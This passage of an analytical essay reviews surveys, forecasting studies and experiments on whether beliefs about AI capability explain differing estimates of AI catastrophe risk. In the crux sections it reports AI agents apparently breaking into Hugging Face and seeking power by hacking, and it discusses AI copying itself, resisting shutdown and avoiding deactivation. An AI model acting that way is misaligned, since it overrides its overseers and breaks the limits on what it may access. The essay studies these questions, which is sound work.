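The even spread is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the sceptics gave displacement before 2100 only about a 0.5% chance, timing could explain the entire gap. Displacement depends on what people allow AI to do as well as what it can do, so this calculation probably overstates the role of capability.

A more direct test comes from a question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, which would take an extraordinary advance in technology. The median forecast was 43% in the worried group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every worried participant. So the sceptics did expect much less of AI in the next few decades. But when they assumed that such growth would happen, their median estimate of existential catastrophe rose only to 0.5%, while the worried group's was 26%. The worried group's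 median was then about 50 times the sceptics', compared with 250 times in the initial estimates.

Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no difference. Some of those eight argued that if companies could get so much useful work out of AI, they must have learned to control it. Convincing someone that AI will progress faster might therefore not make them more worried about catastrophe.

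### Goals and the difficulty of killing everyone

Some of the remaining disagreement was about what goals AI systems would have. The worried group, like Russell, expected almost any ambitious goal to make a capable system resist being switched off, and thought humans might die as a side effect of its plans. The sceptics thought this possible but saw little evidence that it was likely. One compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their kitchens but don't try to wipe out worldwide. A worried participant might answer that humans have wiped out many species unintentionally, by taking their land. Cockroaches survive partly because they do well in our cities, and humans may not do as well in a world that AI systems have changed.

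The sceptics also stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. They might still have expected a terrible disaster with a few survivors, so the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median forecast rose to 1%, but the worried group's was 32%, so most of the disagreement was not about whether a few people would survive.

The two groups also disagreed about how well society would respond to danger. The sceptics expected testing, regulation and alarm at early accidents to help a lot. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the 2025 biosecurity study, gives this view some support. The experts surveyed thought AI could make an epidemic considerably more likely, but their estimates fell nearly back to the original level when they assumed safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.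 Someone can therefore expect AI to become very capable and still give a low risk estimate because they trust people to act, though people may not.

### Closer agreement on a wider set of harms

A participant suggested asking about harms short of existential catastrophe and about later centuries. The organisers put together a list that included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI. The median chance of at least one of these was much closer in the two groups:

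| Period | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' first three figures add up to about 40%, not 30%. Medians of separate answers needn't add up, which is another reason not to rely on any one of these numbers.

The groups disagreed more about how severe the harm would be than about when it would happen. In the first row, where the date is still 2100, adding the lesser harms cut the ratio between the groups from about 170 to less than 5. Extending the period then cut it to 1.3. The sceptics found extinction or near-extinction this century the least plausible outcome, and were far more willing to believe that AI could do great harm. They even gave a higher chance than the worried group, 4% against 2%, to a large fall in well-being by 2100 because people had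 misused AI. One sceptic questioned the groups' labels because they were also concerned about the risk, and another said that even a 1% risk was high.

### Searching for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's risk estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes that would be answered by 2030, so that people could learn who was right without waiting until 2100. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and tested the most promising.

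A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. If you are almost sure an event won't happen, you expect to learn almost nothing by waiting to see whether it does, even if it would alarm you. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weighted how much each event would change a forecaster's mind by the probability that it would happen.

One of the best cruxes concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Would METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild"? The answers of two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, show how this works:

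| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk estimate if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A compromise between the two groups' probabilities puts the chance of the discovery at about 22%. The expected gap afterwards is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, resolving the crux would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

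If METR did find these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more. They can expect to move closer only because METR probably won't find them, which would make Yael slightly less worried. This was typical of the two groups. The crux was expected to bring them together mainly by reassuring the worried forecasters, because the sceptics thought an alarming result very unlikely.

Arithmetic also limits how much a sceptic can expect any crux to raise their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. If they think a big increase is likely, they should raise their estimate now.

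### Why most capability milestones were weak cruxes

The table gives median answers for some of the events that the groups considered. For comparison, their initial risk estimates were 0.10% and 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: worried | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a milestone in coding | 70% | 65% | 0.12% | 25% |
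| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car | 5% | 20% | 0.20% | 25% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI software without being asked | 2% | 10% | 0.21% | 30% |
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 1% | 25% | 1.0% | 25% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two events | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |

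The sceptics thought the coding and mathematics milestones were slightly more likely than the worried group did, but expected them to make almost no difference to the risk. Most participants saw no connection between AI risk and American economic growth of 4% a year. The sceptics already expected AI to become very capable, so another impressive result would be little evidence to them about whether AI would turn against people or escape control.

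Demonstrations of danger, by contrast, would have raised the sceptics' estimates. The METR finding would have raised the median tenfold, and two deadly incidents thirteenfold. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments about what AI might do, but were willing to change their minds if they saw it happen. Even then, their median estimate would have been only around 1%, far below the worried group's.

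The worried group, by contrast, paid most attention to progress in controlling AI. If most careful experts accepted a theoretical solution to that problem, the group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would not change at all. Each group also said it would learn a lot if people it trusted changed their minds. The sceptics had other superforecasters in mind, and the worried group had five well-known safety researchers in mind. If at least three of the five halved their estimates, the worried group's median would fall to 6%, while most sceptics wouldn't change theirs. These answers suggest that the groups' worldviews differ on more than AI.

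### The cruxes in 2026

If the sceptics meant what they said, AI's progress in coding and mathematics since 2023 should have changed their risk estimates very little.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to what the forecasters said would matter. One crux was whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the worried group 30%. The break-in looks like the kind of behaviour this crux describes, but stopping a group of agents isn't clearly the same as trying to disable or destroy the system behind them. The break-in also doesn't settle the METR question by itself, because that question requires evaluators to conclude that AI has all three abilities.

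People also may not react to events in the way they predict. The worried participants expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several of them lowered their estimates within weeks because politicians had started to take an interest. Their median conditional estimate was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question about two deadly incidents, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a similar version. Some of these events have now happened, so asking the same 22 people again would tell us more than their predictions of how they would react.

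The study covered only 22 people. The organisers picked them from opposite ends of the debate, so their answers can't show how strongly beliefs about capability and risk go together in the population. They also picked sceptics who could explain themselves well and were willing to spend weeks on the subject. Someone who thinks AI is a fad would probably not have been invited and might not have accepted. The study is good evidence that a person can expect human-level AI this century and still put the risk of existential catastrophe near one in a thousand, but it doesn't show how many unworried people reason that way.

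## What AI researchers believe about capability and danger

The largest surveys of AI researchers' views come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace, who questioned whether useful AI needs goals of its own, has led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. AI Impacts contacts researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences, regardless of their views, whereas the adversarial collaboration picked people from opposite ends of the debate.

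The main capability question is about "high-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding cases like jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. This is a stricter standard than human-level AI because it includes physical work such as plumbing as well as intellectual work. Researchers estimate when such machines will be feasible, whether or not anyone uses them, and AI Impacts combines their answers into one forecast.

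| Survey | Year by which the machines have a 50% chance of being feasible | Median probability of an outcome as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

The forecasts up to 2023 are from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts collected the last set of answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The figures for that set come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

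In 2016, AI Impacts asked how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be, giving human extinction as an example of "extremely bad". It later added a direct question about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused this question, gives the 2023 median as 5%. The 2024 median was 10%.

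Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, researchers brought their forecast forward by 13 years, but the median risk estimate didn't change. A year later, the forecast moved by only five years, and the median risk estimate doubled. If risk estimates simply followed timelines, the median should have changed more between 2022 and 2023 than in the following year.

### What an unchanged median can hide

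The general form of the direct extinction question has no deadline, so a researcher who only moves their date from 2060 to 2047 has no reason to change their answer. Anna and Ben likewise agreed about the risk over all time.

Some respondents were asked only about the next 100 years, and IFLScience reports that this version also produced an answer of 5%. A deadline that distant makes little difference. Suppose the machines are equally likely to arrive in any year, if they haven't arrived already. A 50% chance of arrival within 37 years then implies about an 85% chance within 100. If the 37 years shrink to 24, the chance within 100 years rises to about 94%. Someone whose estimate of the risk if the machines arrive stayed the same would raise a 5% answer to about 5.6%, and would probably still write 5%.

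The flat median between 2022 and 2023 is therefore roughly what we would expect if researchers had changed their minds only about timing. It is evidence against the idea that people who see AI advancing quickly also come to think it will be more dangerous once it arrives.

The rise to 10% is harder to explain by timing. Under the same assumptions, even a researcher who became certain that the machines would arrive within a century could raise a 5% estimate only to about 5.3%. Perhaps researchers became more pessimistic about what would happen afterwards, or a slightly different mix of people replied.

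The change may also be smaller than it looks. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question. In 2024, the figure was 51% for all versions combined. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double when a few more people choose 10% instead of 5%. The mean answer to the general question rose by only about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

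Medians also don't show how much researchers disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, evidently the same one, as 1%, 10% and 25%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A quarter of the researchers gave estimates of 1% or less, which are closer to the sceptical forecasters' estimates than to those of their colleagues in the top quarter.

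The figures above can't be used to test the statistical reading of the claim, because they summarise dates and risk estimates separately and each survey sampled authors from a different year. The individual answers to the 2023 survey could be used to test it. Of its 2,778 participants, 1,714 gave dates for high-level machine intelligence and 1,321 answered the general extinction question, so at least 257 must have answered both. In a group that size, a correlation as weak as 0.13 would be statistically significant. AI Impacts has also put an anonymised dataset from 2022 online.

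The surveys show that many researchers expect AI to do a lot of good but also think it might be catastrophic. In 2023, 68.3% thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but 48% of these optimists, about a third of all respondents, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Someone who expects AI to become extraordinarily capable has reason to take both extremes seriously, as I. J. Good did in 1965.

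### One researcher, several dates

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, compared with 2047 for every *task*. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in all three surveys up to 2023. In 2024 the date for all occupations was 2098, and the gap was 56 years.

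Nobody knows why the gap is so large. Before the question about all occupations, researchers had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they would otherwise have overlooked. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may also have pictured companies actually replacing their staff, although AI Impacts told them to consider only what was feasible.

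Researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts gives half the researchers a probability and asks for the year, and gives the other half a year and asks for the probability. In 2023, the first group's answers put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. This difference is larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast since the previous survey. Forecasts probably did get shorter, because even 34 years is less than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

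Researchers expected AI to master some individual tasks later than all tasks together. They predicted that AI would take 27 years from 2023, until 2050, to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. But they expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047, which would include solving such problems. One person could not consistently hold both views, although only about 250 people considered each task, and three years is a small difference for forecasts this uncertain.

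AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so the groups that got each one should have had similar beliefs. A researcher who answered 2116 to the question about occupations might well have answered 2047 to the one about tasks, and only the later date would sound like doubt about AI. If the wording of a question can move a date by decades, a single date is a poor measure of what someone believes. This makes it hard to say that a particular researcher underestimates AI, and it could make a strong link between capability beliefs and risk estimates look weak.

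### Who answers the surveys

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about one in ten. It analysed 1,580 of these after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on.

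People who worry about AI may be more likely to respond to surveys about it. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, Paul Christiano considers the case where worried researchers are three times as likely to respond as others. The survey might then show about 40% of researchers giving an outcome as bad as extinction a 10% chance, when the true figure was 20%. The same assumption would cut the 51% in the 2024 survey to about 26%. Nobody has shown that the bias is this large, and even if it is, a quarter of the field would still be a lot of people.

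*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns of a different bias, which is that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. If people who expect little of AI tend to ignore surveys about its future, the surveys will miss many of the people the claim is about.

### Field's two clusters

AI Impacts asks researchers for numerical estimates but not for the beliefs behind them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. He drew the statements from the most common objections to worrying about AI in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

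He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Someone could expect human-level AI well before AI that meets this definition. The table gives the share who agreed with seven of the statements and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
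|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
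| Advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Across the three groups, higher expectations of AI capability go with greater concern about risk, as the claim predicts. Safety researchers were the most likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI, the least likely to think it too far off to worry about, and by far the least likely to call the risks overstated. But people who already take AI risk seriously choose to work on safety, so comparing professions can't show which belief came first. The safety group was also very small, apparently just seven people, since all nine of its averages are whole numbers of sevenths.

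Academics and people in industry fit the pattern less closely. Industry respondents were slightly less inclined than academics to call AGI too far away to worry about, but slightly more inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. The differences may be due to chance, since they are small and only about 14 people from industry answered.

If Field's percentages all describe the same people, doubt among these experts about where current AI is heading often went along with some concern about catastrophic risks. At least 19% thought both that AGI was too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, because 42% and 77% add up to 119%. These views don't necessarily conflict, since the experts may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. At least half of the sample thought researchers should be concerned without agreeing that existing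 methods could produce AGI.

The statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a forecast with a view about priorities, so it isn't a clean measure of beliefs about AI capabilities either.

Field found that several of the other beliefs formed two clusters. In what he calls the "AI as a controllable tool" view, AI will have no goals of its own, people can switch it off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AI will try to preserve itself and gain control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters reflect correlations between answers, so an individual expert may agree with parts of both.

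These views differ mainly on what kind of thing advanced AI will be. The five statements that Field picked out as having the strongest correlations all concern goals, control or the seriousness of the risk. They don't include the "too far away" statement or the one about existing methods. Field says that agreement with the "too far away" statement correlates highly with other beliefs, but he shows those correlations only in a figure.

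People who took the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner. Those who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it built. It would be odd to want AGI soon while thinking it was impossible to build, so many of these unworried people probably don't think that.

Some experts did give reasons based on capability. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another thought neural networks could never produce AGI. But others said the biggest misconception was that AI could simply be turned off, or said the danger came from unethical companies.

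### Familiarity with the case for danger

Field argues that some scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments. Of all his respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, which is the general form of Russell's reply to LeCun. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, with a correlation of −0.23.

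That is a weak link. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for around 5% of the differences in opinion. The handful of safety researchers could have produced most of it. They were roughly 8% of the sample, and their average on the "overstated" statement was about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. If they were also two standard deviations more familiar with the term, which is only a guess, they would produce a correlation of about

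0.08 × 0.92 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 0.2

in the negative direction, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors), only 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about safety. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so knowing more about AI in general doesn't seem to explain their concern.

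A randomised test would help to separate these explanations, and Field included a small one. He gave each expert one of four short texts. One was by Russell, one was an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of very rapid progress in the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. The experts then rated the nine statements again. They became slightly more concerned on average, but not by enough to rule out chance, and they reacted similarly to all four texts.

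Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, comparing final answers would reliably detect only a very large effect, about one point on the five-point scale. The test therefore can't rule out that hearing about rapid progress makes experts moderately more worried. Some of those who read about rapid progress didn't believe the claim. One complained of naive extrapolation from a graph and said that, by the same logic, transistors would eventually become impossibly small.

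Field emailed 1,090 people, including doctoral students, fellows of a safety programme and people who had written conference papers, and about 10% replied. He acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. His results are better evidence of which beliefs people tend to hold together than of how common each belief is.

### Interviews and surveys since 2025

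Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers accepted that AI might come to improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. If more than five of the 25 doubted that such growth would happen, at least one of the doubters must still have considered automated research a severe risk.

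Researchers can also consider a catastrophe fairly likely without it being their biggest worry. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet about half the researchers in that survey gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

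A small survey in October 2026 shows how rare the impossibility claim has become among researchers who answer such questions. Cybernews, a publication about online security, asked 103 people who had published work on AI or contributed to it. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives these answers:

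| View of AGI | Share |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| It will arrive within two years | 24.3% |
| It will take three to five years | 19.4% |
| It cannot be built | 3.9% |

Four respondents (3.9%) believed AGI is impossible. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten respondents gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance. If that means fewer than half, more than fifty people did not put the chance that high, and at most four of them could have done so because they believed AGI is impossible. About 66% of respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so on the same assumption, at least 16% of the sample expected AGI that soon and still did not put the risk of catastrophe as high as 10%.

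Milder doubts about capability were much more common. Slightly over half of respondents thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6% thought the same of artificial superintelligence, which would far surpass the best human experts in many fields. Researchers who expect AGI soon but see no route from there to superintelligence would have much the same reason to give low risk estimates as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration. The published figures don't show whether the people who doubted superintelligence also gave low estimates. Even a random sample of 103 people could be off by about ten percentage points.

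When Cybernews asked respondents about the greatest danger from AI in the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, and 28.2% chose effects on society, such as the concentration of power. Fewer chose AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend.

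## What the public believes, and what happens when people are told AI is close

Few of the AI researchers who answer surveys think human-level AI is impossible, but the claim that people dismiss AI risk because they underestimate AI is mostly about people outside the field. Some of them certainly reason like the man whose chatbot sent him down a street that doesn't exist. Polls give some idea of how many do, and a few experiments show how people react when told that AI is close.

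### Why some Americans reject the warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, which asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. Of these, 342 (31%) disagreed. The researchers sorted their explanations by theme, and one explanation could count under several themes.

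| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11.2% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7.3% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 6.7% |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 0.9% |

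The "not yet" and "not capable" answers most clearly express doubt about AI's abilities. About 8% of everyone asked gave one of these reasons, or slightly fewer if some people gave both. Roughly three quarters of the people who rejected the statement gave neither.

Some of the "not yet" answers resemble the reasoning of the man with the chatbot. One person wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages," and concluded that we weren't close to extinction by AI. Another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years later we were still here. Many concluded from AI's current limits that they didn't need to worry now, which is safe only if a warning will come in time to prepare.

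The "not capable" answers are more mixed. Some people thought AI was nowhere near intelligent enough to be dangerous, but others thought it would never be conscious, or would have no reason to take over because it felt no emotion. Russell's argument about faulty objectives doesn't require AI to be conscious or feel emotion, so someone could give either of the last two answers while expecting AI to become extremely capable.

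The table could also understate doubts about capability, because the researchers counted only what people explicitly wrote. Someone who wrote that AI would never cause extinction may have been thinking that it would never be clever enough. If everyone who gave that answer was thinking this, the share of dissenters with doubts about capability would rise from about a quarter to about half.

The most common reason for disagreeing, that other problems matter more, came partly from the wording of the statement. Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics, which someone can do while still thinking AI is quite dangerous. Others brought up climate change. Among dissenters younger than the median age, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older ones. Half of the dissenters were 30 or younger, so a sample that matched the country's age range would probably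 have produced fewer such answers.

People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Suppose a woman finds the idea of AI killing everyone ridiculous because it reminds her of a film, but when a pollster asks her why, she says that Siri mishears her. If Siri improves, she will still find the idea ridiculous. The error can also go the other way. Someone who privately thinks AI is a toy may talk about climate change because it sounds more responsible. Rethink Priorities warns of such after-the-fact explanations, and adds that people may have several reasons, each enough on its own to keep them disagreeing.

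### Americans who expect superhuman AI but not extinction

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults about AI's capabilities and dangers, and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to eventually become more intelligent than people, while 15% thought this was not at all likely. Only 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years.

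At least 45% of Americans (67% minus 22%) thought AI was likely to overtake human intelligence but didn't think it was likely to cause extinction within 50 years. They make up more than half of the 78% who didn't think extinction likely. The 15% who saw no chance of superhuman intelligence make up at most a fifth of that 78%, so the belief that it's impossible can't be the main reason for the public's low estimates of extinction risk.

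Late timelines could still explain part of the difference, because the question about extinction had a deadline and the one about intelligence did not.

Rethink Priorities also looked at which beliefs went with everyday worry about AI. Worry was most strongly linked to expecting AI to do more harm than good, less strongly to expecting extinction, and less strongly still to expecting superhuman intelligence. Expecting AI to become very capable could still affect worry indirectly, since it may lead people to expect more harm. An estimated 72% of people worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. When asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

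Older people were more doubtful about superhuman AI than younger people and less likely to see any chance of extinction, as the statistical reading of the claim predicts. Yet the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause in AI research. Women also doubted superhuman AI more than men did, but they were more pessimistic about AI's overall effects and more supportive of a pause. Evidently, people who expect little of AI can still dislike where it is going. For example, someone who thinks AI is stupid may want a pause because companies are letting it decide on loans and job applications.

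### A public that expected AI sooner than the experts did

Whether the public underestimates AI depends on how pollsters ask. In Sentience Institute's 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a representative sample of Americans gave median estimates of two years until AGI, and five years until both human-level AI and superintelligence. AI researchers that year gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, and in December the Metaculus forecast for AGI was August 2032.

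Taken literally, these answers mean that the typical American expected AI to advance much faster than experts did. But Sentience Institute deliberately gave no definitions, and it is hard to know what people meant by a general AI that would arrive three years before a human-level one. Some may have taken "artificial general intelligence" to mean a better chatbot. In the same survey, 48% said they were concerned that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Some of these answers may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with statements, because 71% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation to slow AI down, while 37% agreed with a reversed statement opposing it.

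A separate analysis of the same 1,099 people, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), compares their sense of risk with how often they used AI or came across news about it. Those with more exposure saw slightly less risk (a correlation of −0.11), whereas they should have seen more if people were calm because they didn't know what AI could do. People who trusted AI systems more also saw less risk, and this correlation was much stronger (−0.43). Neither result settles whether underestimating AI makes people less worried, because frightened people may avoid AI, and people can trust a chatbot without thinking it clever. The data are public, so a researcher could check directly whether the people with the shortest timelines were also the most concerned.

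Swedes seemed far more doubtful than the Americans. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed 1,026 people between June and October 2024, and only 28.4% thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. The question probably explains part of the difference, because Swedes had to choose between "will" and "will not" and had to consider every type of job. AI researchers also gave much later dates when asked about every type of job than when asked about tasks.

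More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected AI that could do every job as well as a person, so at least one in twenty must have expected the first but not the second. These beliefs don't necessarily contradict each other, since a machine might be able to outwit every government but unable to do some manual jobs. But the result shows that people don't always see human-level AI as a step towards catastrophe, so they can doubt that it's coming and still fear catastrophe.

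Fors Connolly and colleagues then sorted people into three groups by their expectations about unemployment, democracy, living standards, medicine and uncontrollable superintelligence. The groups' answers show how far low concern went with low expectations:

| Group | Share of sample | Expect medical breakthroughs | Expect better living standards | Expect uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
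| Optimists | 46.7% | 96% | 60% | 11% |
| Ambivalents | 42.2% | 81% | 30% | 65% |
| Sceptics | 11.2% | 33% | 0% | about 11% |

The last figure follows from the other two groups and the overall total. The claim describes the sceptics, who expected AI to do little good or harm, but there were too few of them to explain most of the lack of concern. About two thirds of Swedes didn't expect uncontrollable superintelligence. On these figures, around 63% of those people were optimists and only about 15% were sceptics. The researchers didn't consider whether people expected human-level AI when they formed the groups, so many of the optimists may still have doubted that AI would reach that level.

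Among people who gave dates for both human-level AI and uncontrollable superintelligence, the two dates correlated at 0.70, so those who expected one soon usually expected the other soon. Some of this correlation may come from a general habit of choosing early or late dates. Dates for medical breakthroughs and better living standards, which have no obvious connection with losing control, also correlated at 0.59.

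### The closest thing to a direct comparison

A German study provides the most direct test of whether people who expect more of AI also see more risk in it. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, from AI creating many jobs to AI destroying humanity. Each person rated a random 15 of these on how likely they were within ten years and how much personal risk they posed.

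Members of the public who thought the developments more likely also tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (0.21). Differences in expectations account for only about 4% of the differences in perceived risk. Some of the correlation could come from chance in which developments each person was given, because someone given several that were both likely and frightening would rate both likelihood and risk highly. Among the experts, the correlation was 0.14 and could easily have been due to chance.

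Comparing the two groups gives the opposite pattern, since the experts expected more of AI but were less worried about it. On a scale from −100% to 100%, the experts averaged 25.2% for likelihood and 19.3% for risk, while the public averaged 12.7% and 34.7%. The experts also expected more benefit, and they may have felt less exposed to personal harm, such as losing a job. They even thought AI was less likely to destroy humanity than the public did.

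The study is about personal risk from a wide range of developments, so it could miss a stronger link between expecting superhuman AI and expecting extinction. Still, its results make it unlikely that simply being impressed by AI has much to do with how dangerous people find it overall.

### Telling people that AI is close

An experiment can test whether beliefs about AI's capabilities cause worry, which surveys can't do. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups (the abstract of their paper is in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). Three groups read a prediction that "transformative AI" would lead to job losses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth read no prediction.

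According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the texts described experts who thought machine learning and robotics could replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for various policies.

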